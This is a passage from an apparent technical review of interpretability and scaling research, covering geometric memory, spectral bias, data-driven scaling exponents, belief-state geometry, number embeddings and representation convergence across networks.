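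The remaining candidate is description length, the idea that training favours whichever solution takes less information to write down. A lookup table takes about log₂|V| bits per edge to name the neighbour, where |V| is the number of nodes, while a geometry stores coordinates for every node. For a ring of 15 nodes, the table takes about 59 bits, or 117 if it stores both directions of every edge. Two coordinates per node take about 87 bits by the formula Noroozizadeh and colleagues use. The sizes are similar because a ring has as many edges as nodes. In a graph with far more edges than nodes, the geometry could be much shorter.

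It is debatable which parameters to count, though. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies facts such as people's birthplaces and occupations. If the embeddings are random, the rest of the network must grow in proportion to the number of facts. If the network can learn its embeddings, each person's vector can combine the vectors of all the answers about that person, and the other layers only need to select the right one. The size of those layers can then grow with just the logarithm of the number of people. The total number of parameters is similar, because the embedding table now stores the facts. Trained networks found this solution, and their other layers still worked for a new set of facts when the researchers gave the people suitable new embeddings.

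So learned embeddings can save a lot of space elsewhere in a network, but not overall. A transformer has an embedding table anyway, which might favor this solution, but neither paper shows that this is why gradient descent finds it.

### Spectral bias

To find out where the global structure comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues turned to a much simpler network, similar to the graph-embedding method Node2Vec. It has one vector per node and turns the dot products of these vectors into probabilities with a softmax. With the vectors in the rows of V, each training step adds ηCV to V, where

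C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ.

The matrix A has a 1 for every edge and 0 elsewhere, and D⁻¹ divides each row by that node's number of neighbours. P contains the predicted probabilities, so D⁻¹A − P is the error in the predictions.

On a ring, the eigenvectors of C are waves, as they were for the months. If the starting vectors are perpendicular and long enough, every node at first predicts mainly itself, and P is close to the identity matrix. A wave with k cycles around a ring of 15 nodes then has the eigenvalue 2cos(2πk/15) − 2. This is −0.17 for one cycle, −0.66 for two and −3.96 for seven, the fastest wave. Waves with negative eigenvalues shrink, and the fast waves disappear first because their eigenvalues are the most negative. As the vectors become less perpendicular, the predictions spread to other nodes, and the eigenvalue of the slowest waves rises to zero. These waves stop shrinking,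 so only the sine and cosine with one cycle remain. They form a circle when plotted against each other.

This preference for the leading eigenvectors of the graph is called *spectral bias*. Slow waves contain global information because they also dominate when we follow many edges. In a random walk on the ring, the wave with one cycle keeps 91% of its size at each step and the wave with two cycles keeps 67%, so after ten steps 40% of the first is left but only 2% of the second. Two nodes with similar values on the slow wave are therefore close in the graph, even if they share no edge.

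Earlier theories explained this bias by a limited number of dimensions, regularization or early stopping. In Karkada and colleagues' model of word2vec, for example, longer training adds finer waves, whereas here it removes them. The network also used only two dimensions for 15 nodes, although it had 100 available. The account here is partly proved and partly based on observation. It assumes that P keeps the same eigenvectors as the table of dot products. Symmetry guarantees this for a ring whose vectors start perpendicular, but nobody has proved it for graphs in general. Very long training may also make all the vectors alike, so stopping early may still be necessary.

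Given the same edges, a deeper network can place neighbouring nodes far apart and nodes two steps away close together. This happens because a network with another layer can represent waves that alternate between positive and negative from one node to the next. These waves have negative eigenvalues in A, which the simple network can't represent because it uses the same vectors for input and output. Connecting every node to itself mostly removed this alternating pattern.

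### What remains unexplained in transformers

The simple network has no matrix between its input and output vectors, so it can't store an ordinary lookup table. Its equations can therefore explain what the geometry looks like, but not why a transformer learns it instead of a table that fits equally well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the geometry is messier in transformers than in the simple network. They conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of memory, but leave open how the two compete. Their transformers were fairly small and were trained on artificial graphs, not language.

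Some of the training settings that affect the outcome are known. The researchers trained a network with one layer between its embeddings and its output on the same ring for 10,000 steps, and varied the settings:

| Spread of starting embeddings | Learning rate | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | Geometry |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | Weaker geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | Lookup table |
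| 1 | 0.1 | None | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10 | More geometric, with zigzags |

Small starting embeddings and higher learning rates favoured geometry over a lookup table, and so did weight decay when the starting embeddings were large. This contrast resembles the one between feature learning and the lazy regime, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that the comparison is imperfect, because learning a lookup table also requires substantial changes to the network's weights.

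### Is geometric memory inherited?

This geometry is arguably inherited, since anyone with the list of edges could compute the eigenvectors of the graph and predict which nodes will be close together. The global structure is absent from each edge taken separately but present in the full list, although Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe it as new information that isn't in the data. Similarly, the months remained arranged in a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between months, because other words supplied the missing information, as chains of edges do here.

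The argument against calling the geometry inherited is that a lookup table also records the same edges accurately. The month embeddings had too few dimensions to reproduce the whole table of co-occurrences, but the networks in the graph experiments could store every edge. Changing only the spread of the starting embeddings could make a network learn a lookup table instead of a geometry. The existence of the geometry therefore depends on learning and fits the definition of "created by learning", even though its content comes from the data.

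This is a more extreme case of selection than the choice between a circle and an ellipse of months, because one of the two possible solutions has no visible shape. It also differs from the pentagon, where the data don't determine the order of the features. Here, we can use the edges of a ring to predict the order in which a network will arrange the nodes if it arranges them at all, but whether it does also depends on how it was trained.

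## Synthetic sequences with adjustable statistics

Artificial graphs can also help test the popular suggestion that a model's loss follows a power law because its training data do. Natural text follows Zipf's law and has both long-range correlations and a hierarchy. Removing one of these properties while keeping the rest is hard, but researchers who generate their own sequences can choose the statistics.

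### How power-law data could give a power-law loss

Suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, that the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−α, and that a model learns the most common skills first. A model with the first n skills still makes errors on all the others, so its remaining loss is proportional to

Σ_{k>n} k^−α ≈ n^−(α−1)/(α − 1),

provided α is greater than 1. If each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, then D training examples are enough for a number of skills that grows as D^(1/α), and the loss falls as D^−(α−1)/α. With α = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, so eight times as much data halves the remaining loss.

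The same sum applies to principal components, because a model that captures the top n components misses the variance in all the others. If the CIFAR-10 exponent of 1.35 held at every rank, the missing variance would fall as n^−0.35. Barkeshli and colleagues note that many theoretical papers derive such laws for linear models with squared error, which is quite different from a transformer predicting the next token.

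This argument shows at most that power laws in the data are sufficient. To find out whether they are necessary, we need data without power laws.

### Random walks on a graph

Barkeshli and colleagues made such data from a random graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, in which every possible edge was equally likely. A walk moves repeatedly from a node to one of its neighbours (about 13 on average), each with equal probability. The sequence of visited nodes is the text, and each node is a token. Neither node frequencies nor pair frequencies follow a power law.

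They trained two-layer transformers of various sizes on various amounts of this data. The loss above its floor still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 in the number of parameters and 0.75 in the number of tokens. An exponential curve with its own floor fitted worse, with a squared error about 7 times larger for parameters and 24 times larger for data.

They also tried graphs of other sizes and walks that favour some edges over others. The unequal edge weights make the transition probabilities fall exponentially with rank, so these data still have no power law. Scale-free graphs, in which a few nodes have very many neighbours, do have a power law.

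| Graph | Power law in the data | Exponent in parameters | Exponent in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges | No | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 8,192 nodes, 53,292 edges | No | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| The same, unequal weights | No | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Scale-free, 8,192 nodes, 49,131 edges | Yes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | No | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| The same, unequal weights | No | 2.17 | 0.85 |

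On the three graphs with 8,192 nodes, the data exponent was nearly the same with and without a power law in the data. Graph size affected the exponent much more. But unequal weights improved the power-law fit relative to the exponential fit in three of the four comparisons, so the statistics of the data may affect how well a power law fits.

### The objection from counting

A power law in the amount of data is less surprising than it sounds, because simple counting also produces one. If we estimate the probabilities of m outcomes from D observations, our average loss exceeds the minimum by about (m − 1)/(2D). For a six-sided die and 1,000 rolls, that is 0.0025 nats. A walker on the graph rolls a different die at each node. Adding up the errors over all nodes, Barkeshli and colleagues get an excess loss of

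(2E − n)/(2D)

for E edges and n nodes, or about 49,000/D for the main graph. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, and it requires neither a neural network nor a power law in the data.

So we can infer little about deep learning from the existence of a data exponent. But counting doesn't explain why the exponent was 0.75 on one graph and 1.36 on another, and we can infer nothing from it about the number of parameters.

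Here too, a learner can do better than counting, because all the neighbours of a node are equally likely and it only has to find out which edges exist. After a million tokens, the counting formula gives an excess loss of about 0.05 nats, but only about one in 12,000 of the possible moves has yet to appear in the walks, and that share shrinks exponentially. The loss of such a learner could therefore fall roughly exponentially. The transformers' loss followed a power law instead, which must partly reflect how they learn.

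Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop in a network's activations even when the data have none, and might then drive the loss, but they haven't tested this. They also warn that the exponents depend on the range of the fit, and that the random-graph results needed a careful search for good training settings.

### Simplified versions of English

They then made the data gradually more like language. The simplest version chooses each token using only the one before it, with pair frequencies taken from a collection of educational web pages. For the next two versions, they trained a one-layer and a two-layer transformer on those pages and used the models' output as training text. The floor of the loss roughly measures how unpredictable the next token remains.

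| Training text | Floor of the loss (nats) | Exponent in parameters | Exponent in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pair statistics only | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Every row used a two-layer transformer with the same settings, so the text caused the changes in the exponents. Most of the change in the parameter exponent came between the text generated from word pairs and the text generated by a one-layer transformer. But the exponents also depend on the training setup. With longer contexts, larger batches and a different rule for scaling the starting weights and learning rates, the exponents for real web text were 0.35 and 0.51.

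### Predicting the exponent from text statistics

If the exponent comes from the text, it should be possible to calculate it without looking at a loss curve. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for the amount of data, using two measurements:

- The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β.
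- The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its minimum as n^−γ.

With P training tokens, the random error in a measured correlation is about 1/√P. Correlations at distance n stand out from this noise only if n^−β is larger than 1/√P, so the greatest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). If a model makes good use of every token within that distance and none beyond it, its loss above the minimum falls as

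P^−γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data would make the usable context 3.7 times as long and lower the excess loss by 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The loss curves of transformers trained from scratch were consistent with both predictions, and the formula had no adjustable parameters.

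This is the most direct evidence that language models inherit a scaling exponent, though γ is hard to measure without a model because there are far too many possible contexts to count. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated the uncertainty from the losses of trained networks. They got consistent values from two kinds of transformer, from Mamba and from a method based on looking up word sequences, so γ is probably a property of the text.

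The derivation also assumes that the network quickly learns everything within the usable distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to violate this assumption. Convolutional networks can do better than the formula predicts on the artificial hierarchical grammars described earlier. A range of deep networks therefore inherit the exponent, but not every learner does.

The tests also covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, far below the context lengths of current models. The main comparison rescales the whole loss, not just the part above its floor. Barkeshli and colleagues, who fitted a floor, found data exponents between 0.36 and 0.55 for web text. The fitting method may explain part of the gap between the two results.

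### An exponent of one third

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the scaling exponents of large language models hardly depend on the data. In their account, the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time because learning through a softmax slows once the predictions become confident. Large models usually train on each token only once, so the amount of data grows with training time, and the loss falls with the same exponent in both. The data would then affect only the coefficient of the power law.

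A small example shows how a softmax can produce this exponent. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the correct one scores higher by s × m. The margin m takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often, and training can only change the scale s. For large s, the average loss, log(1 + e^(−sm)) averaged over m, is about 0.82/s, and nearly all of it comes from contexts where the two tokens are almost tied. Gradient descent then increases s at a rate of 0.82/s², so s grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

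These data contain no power law, but the exponent still depends on how common near-ties are. If the density of margins were proportional to m, so that near-ties were rarer, the same calculation would give an exponent of 1/2.

Liu and Gore fitted the loss curves of four Pythia models and got exponents from 0.31 to 0.37. To reconcile this with the lower values from text statistics, they suggest that the data determine the exponent early in training, when predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the softmax determines it later. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) places the effect inside the network. In the language models it studied, the scores of some attention heads grew with an exponent close to 1/3, but the output layer's scores did not.

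The random graphs don't settle this, since predictions among 13 equally likely nodes never become confident. A better test would be to train the same large model for a long time on two texts with different values of γ/(2β). Liu and Gore's theory predicts that the late exponents would agree.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Researchers can also use generated sequences to study which internal vectors accompany good predictions. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Someone who sees only the symbols can't know the current state, but can calculate the probability of each state. This list of probabilities is called a *belief state*.

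Their main example has three states, which we can call A, B and C. At each step the process stays where it is with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other states with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. If η is the current belief and the next symbol is x, the new belief is

η(new) = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

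where row i and column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ contain the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x.

We start with a probability of 1/3 for each state. After the symbol A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose B comes next. The state may have changed between the two symbols, which makes the belief less certain: (0.77, 0.11, 0.11). We then multiply each probability by the chance that its state emits B and rescale the results so that they add up to 1, which gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

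| Symbols so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A, A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| B, A | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

A belief made up of three probabilities that add up to 1 corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each symbol maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next symbol does the same to the result. The beliefs for all possible sequences therefore form a fractal, which anyone who knows the process can calculate in advance.

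Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol. They then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional final vectors to the correct beliefs, and the mapped vectors formed the fractal.

Several controls tested whether a linear map with 64 inputs was flexible enough to produce the fractal by itself. The fractal still appeared when the map was fitted on 20% of the sequences and used to plot the other 80%. When the beliefs were assigned to the wrong sequences, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became sharper over the course of training.

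In this process, though, the belief is easy to work out from the next-symbol probabilities, so the network might represent only its predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Whatever the first bit is, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network that kept only its next-symbol prediction would lose the first bit, which it needs to predict the third. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and those between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The match with beliefs required combining vectors from all the layers.

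The belief geometry is derived from the data, in the sense used here, because its formula includes nothing about the network. Its linear form is a case of selection, because other solutions exist. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### Trained and untrained networks

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found the same belief geometry in transformers and recurrent networks. They concluded that the geometry comes from training, not from the architecture, because networks with random weights fit it poorly.

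*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) found a different result with small transformers and processes with four hidden states. In the easiest process, where the symbols gave the most information about the state, a linear probe on the trained network explained 92.5% of the variance in the beliefs. But a probe on an untrained copy and a probe that received only the last four tokens were about as accurate.

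The two findings may be compatible. The states in X's main experiment change more often than those in the three-state example, so older symbols matter less, and an untrained network still preserves information about recent symbols. X's training was also short.

Editing the trained networks was more informative. X replaced a vector with the average vector for a chosen hidden state. In the easiest process, this reduced the distance between the network's prediction and the correct prediction for that state from 0.79 to 0.32. Using the average for a wrong state instead increased the distance to 0.94. The effect disappeared when the symbols revealed little about the state.

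Longer training doesn't necessarily bring a network closer to the exact beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on the three-state process for ten million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues did. The gap between the loss and its minimum and the belief probe's error both fell roughly as power laws. But when training continued to 100 million steps for one network, its probe error rose again and seemed to level off. A transformer of limited size can't compute the exact beliefs, so the network may have been approaching a nearby solution it could represent.

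### How attention changes the fractal

The formula for beliefs processes the symbols one at a time, but attention processes all the earlier symbols at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a one-layer transformer handles this difference. The final vectors formed a fractal that matched the correct beliefs, but the vectors between the attention step and the rest of the layer formed a different fractal.

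Attention can only add up separate contributions from earlier symbols. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore calculated how each symbol alone would change an observer's starting belief and added up these changes. If the process moves to each of the other states with probability x, a symbol's effect is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. The network's attention weights decayed at almost exactly this rate, whatever the symbols were.

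The sum differs from the correct belief because the effect of new evidence should depend on what the observer already believes. In one of the processes studied, x is 0.15 and a state emits its own letter with probability 0.6. After five A's in a row, the sum gives state A a probability of 0.90, while the correct value is 0.81. The rest of the layer is nonlinear and transforms the intermediate fractal into the correct one.

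The data can also determine how many attention heads the network needs. If x is above 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative, and a symbol that is evidence for state A now is evidence against it one step later. Attention weights can't be negative, so a network with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. With two heads, one added contributions and the other subtracted them, and the network reached the predicted solution. The intermediate shape depends on both the data and the architecture, although the final shape follows from the data alone.

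### A hidden ring in ordinary-looking text

These processes use a handful of symbols rather than words. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes a more realistic version. Jerpelea generated 400,000 short documents with Gemma 2 2B while pushing the model's internal vectors along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the hidden state. At each token, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

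A linear probe on the new model identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole process. The average vectors of the eight states also formed a ring in the correct order. But this ring could be an artefact, because just after a switch a vector may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour. This would pull the averages of neighbouring states together.

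Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only the text before each document's first switch. The ring disappeared from the top two principal components. A direct search for a circle with the states in the correct order still found one that explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than for any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In a second model, trained on text whose hidden state could jump to any of the other seven states, the correct order did not stand out from the others.

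The ring is weak, since the average over all possible orders is always 2/7, or 29%. But this experiment is close to the one missing from the work on months, because a transformer was trained from scratch and only the transition statistics of the text were changed. The eight directions had no natural order, so their order in the ring must have come from the transitions.

Evidence from ordinary language models is more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) identified 13 groups of features in Gemma 2 9B that might form belief triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Only a few of these groups had a shape in which position helped with prediction more than the individual features did, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

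### Rare words and learning from the prompt

Adjustable data had already helped explain *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan et al., 2022) varied the Zipf exponent and the *burstiness* of artificial training sequences. The Zipf exponent sets how unequal the frequencies of the items are. Burstiness is the tendency of an item to appear several times close together and then not for a long time, like a character's name in a novel.

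Transformers developed in-context learning when the data were bursty and contained many rare items. They could also store the common items in their weights when item frequencies were Zipf-like. Recurrent networks trained on the same kind of data did not develop in-context learning, so in these experiments it required both suitable data and a suitable architecture.

*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) looked for the same relationship in real text. It measured burstiness by the Zipf exponent within each training sequence, which is lower when words repeat in bursts. It compared ways of combining documents into sequences of the same length and found that a lower exponent often accompanied better in-context learning. But a method that stopped attention from crossing between documents did significantly better than another method with the same exponent,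 so burstiness can't explain that difference.

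## The same data given to different learners

The experiments with generated sequences mostly changed the data and kept the learner the same. Keeping the data the same and changing the learner tests how far a text or task determines a network's representations. Fu and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of this kind, using number embeddings. The embeddings' repetition at periods 2, 5 and 10 hardly depends on the learner, but whether the last digit can be read from them depends on it a great deal.

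### Spikes everywhere, remainders only in some models

A Fourier transform of the number embeddings, taken in order from 0, measures how well a wave of each period fits them. A *spike* at period 10 means that the wave with that period has much more power than waves with slightly different periods. Fu and colleagues call it *spectral convergence* when different models have the same spikes, and *geometric convergence* when linear probes can read remainders from all the models' embeddings.

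The spikes appear in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in recurrent models such as Mamba, and in the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The raw counts of numbers in the training text have the same spikes, probably because people write round numbers like 50 and 200 more often than nearby numbers.

The controlled comparison used several networks trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. The scores below range from 0 (chance) to 100 (a perfect probe).

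| Representation | Even or odd | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| LSTM | Chance | Chance |
| Frequency of each number, no model | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM was smaller than the others, with 232 million parameters against about 320 million, and it used the optimizer AdamW, while the top two rows used Muon. Neither difference is likely to explain its failure. The transformer still scored 72 for the last digit with AdamW, and plain residual connections need no extra weights. Gated DeltaNet also did better with Muon than with AdamW (78 against 70). Mamba-2 was the only one of the three designs that did better with AdamW.

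### Class means and scatter

A theorem explains how a network can have spikes without readable remainders. Sort the N numbers into classes by their remainder after division by T, and let Φ be the total Fourier power at period T and its fractions (T/2, T/3 and so on). Then

average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean = Φ/N.

The power therefore depends only on where the class means are. For a probe to work, the members of each class must also be close to their mean.

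Suppose that even numbers average +1 along some axis, odd numbers average −1, and both are normally distributed around their means. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a cutoff at zero sorts 97.7% of numbers correctly, which is a score of 95. With a standard deviation of 20, it sorts 52% correctly, for a score of 4. The power at period 2 is the same in both cases. Scatter at right angles to the axis does not affect the score.

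The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class spread to within-class scatter was about a hundred times smaller. The LSTM's scatter was also uneven, with variance 8,569 times larger in the widest direction than in the narrowest. Residual connections reduced this ratio to 1,048.

Fu and colleagues also state that no linear probe can beat chance when the power is zero, which is slightly too strong. If four even numbers have the embeddings −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four odd numbers all have 0, both means are 0 and the power at period 2 is zero. Yet a cutoff at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight correctly. The statement holds for logistic regression, the linear probe they use, because with equal means its best fit gives the embedding zero weight.

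### Which parts of the text matter

Fu and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw and also tried several milder changes, always with the same transformer and Muon optimizer. In one, they replaced the numbers in each sequence with numbers from other documents, keeping their original order. In the others, they kept the text and limited what the network could use at once.

| Change | Last-digit score |
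|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| At most 64 tokens visible together | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| At most 2 tokens visible together | 40.6 |
| Numbers taken from other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random | Chance |

The spikes remained after every change. A two-token window gave a better score than full-length text with the wrong numbers, so the words next to a number are an important source. Other nearby numbers account for much of the rest.

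Word co-occurrence counts contain some of this information. On the same text, embeddings computed from counts scored 27 and word2vec scored 29. The transformer scored 45 even when it could use only one number at a time, so it extracts more of this information from the text than those methods do.

The transformer scored only 63.5 for remainders after division by 5, although a number's last digit determines them. The probe may be responsible for the low score. If the ten digits lay in order on a circle, a linear probe could pick out each digit, but it couldn't separate 0 and 5 from 1 and 6. The centre of the circle is halfway between the two digits in each pair, so the probe would have to put the centre in both groups.

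Scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 were near chance in these networks. Some larger pretrained models do better. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 84 for division by 7 and 92 for division by 9. It differs from the small networks in both size and training text, so either could explain the higher scores.

### Numbers learned from addition alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into groups of three digits. To add 412,700 and 105,600, the network has to add 700 and 600, write 300 and carry 1. Each group in the answer is therefore a remainder after division by 1,000. With either optimizer, the probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

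When all the numbers and sums were below 1,000, each was a single token and nothing had to wrap around. Probe accuracy stayed near chance, and the spikes varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights. This comparison also changes the amount of data, because only about 500,000 such sums exist. A further experiment avoided that problem by using six-digit addition with two tokenizers. Spikes and readable remainders appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it gave most numbers a single token.

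The base mattered as well. After training on addition in base 15, remainders for 3, 5 and 15 were readable, but with base 16 no remainders could be read above chance. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, which lets a network split the problem into two smaller ones, while 16 is a power of 2. Sums in base 16 also wrap around, so wrapping around alone can't make remainders readable.

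### Features learned equally well but represented unequally

The networks trained on web text may have differed in how much they learned about numbers. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) studies networks that learn every feature almost perfectly, so the remaining difference is in how they represent each feature.

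The simplest network received 32 zeros and ones and had two outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output indicated whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The correct values of each output were 0 and 1 equally often, the two outputs were independent of each other, and the network got both right on new examples. According to a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, a linear regression on the easy output explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while a regression on the hard output explained about 5%.

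The order of learning accounts for part of the gap. Networks learn the easy feature almost immediately, and its share of the variance keeps growing while they learn the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The other part of the gap comes from the measure. A network can represent a copied input in essentially one way, but it can compute whether a count is odd in several ways. For two inputs, it can check for "at least one but not both", or for "the first alone or the second alone". These methods need different intermediate quantities, and a regression on the final answer misses much of their variance. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four inputs. The gap vanished when they used this measure and trained the hard feature first, but either change alone left a gap.

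A feature present in 50% of examples also explained more variance than one present in 10%. Some of this difference would arise even if the network treated the two features identically. If a feature shifts the vectors by a fixed distance whenever it is present, its variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of examples that contain it. That product is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one.

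The preference for easy features is widespread but not universal. With pictures of single objects, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance in the representations of plain convolutional networks. In ResNets, shape accounted for the most, although they too learned colour first. With three objects in each picture and simpler labels, the ResNets favoured colour and texture. In the small network, combining dropout with Adam could lead to a slight preference for the hard feature at the end of training.

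These biases can distort comparisons between networks. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares two networks by computing the distances between their representations of all pairs of inputs, then correlating one network's distances with the other's. By this measure, two networks that both computed whether a count was odd could look less similar to each other than to a network that only copied its inputs. PCA has the same weakness, because the top two components of the small network showed the easy feature but not the hard one.

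Although the hard feature's representation was weak, adding a small vector along its direction flipped the network's answer for that feature and left the other answer unchanged. The experiments used small networks and artificial tasks with labels for every feature, so they don't show how large such biases are in a language model.

### The same picture from two networks

A stricter test keeps the entire function fixed. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used networks that each produce one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. We can draw a picture of each hidden unit's output in the same way.

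The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from 15 images. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that drew the favourites, adding units and connections over time. One of the resulting networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that does the same computation. They then gave the layered network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, using all 65,536 pixels at each of 100,000 steps.

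The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, the hidden units show unrelated patterns that become symmetrical only at the output, and changing the weights distorts the skull. The results were similar for images of a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues call the trained kind a *fractured entangled representation*, because it builds one regularity from several separate pieces and mixes up things that should be independent.

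They checked two simple objections. The first was that the evolved networks use unusual activation functions such as sines, but networks with only ReLU were also tangled. The second was that the trained network might have the same tidy structure along other axes, so they applied PCA to its hidden layers and changed its weights along random directions. PCA made the network look only slightly more orderly, and the random changes still distorted the skull image.

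They think the order of discovery explains the difference. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between steps 20 and 36, long before the skull appeared, and later generations built on that symmetry. Gradient descent instead optimized for the skull from the start. An earlier experiment supports the idea that the fixed goal matters more than the algorithm. When the same kind of evolution was given a Picbreeder image as its target, it found larger networks than the originals.

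This is good evidence that a function doesn't determine its representation. It is weaker evidence about learners given the same data, because these learners weren't. Gradient descent received one picture, while the evolved network also benefited from many choices made by people, who like symmetry. The comparison covers three pictures and was made by eye, without a similarity score. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many skulls, which might make it represent their symmetry only once, but they haven't tried it.

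### Do large models converge?

The results from these small networks don't rule out that differences between learners fade as models grow. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, even when some are trained on images and others on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, large models inherit their representations more from the world that the data describe than from any particular dataset.

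The evidence comes from a measure called *mutual nearest neighbours*, computed on 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture-caption pair, one list holds the ten pictures whose vectors are closest to the picture's in an image model, and another holds the ten captions whose vectors are closest to the caption's in a language model. The score is the average share of picture-caption pairs that appear in both lists. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

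Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more like those of image models when compared on Wikipedia images and their captions. The researchers suggest three reasons for this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which leaves fewer to choose from. They acknowledge that the similarity is limited when different kinds of data carry different information, since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

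### Scores that grow with the network

Some of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares two networks' tables of dot products between their vectors for each pair of inputs. If the vectors are pure noise with d dimensions, CKA for n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. Real vectors use their dimensions unevenly, so the effect on them is smaller, but wider networks still look more alike. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which raises the best match expected by chance.

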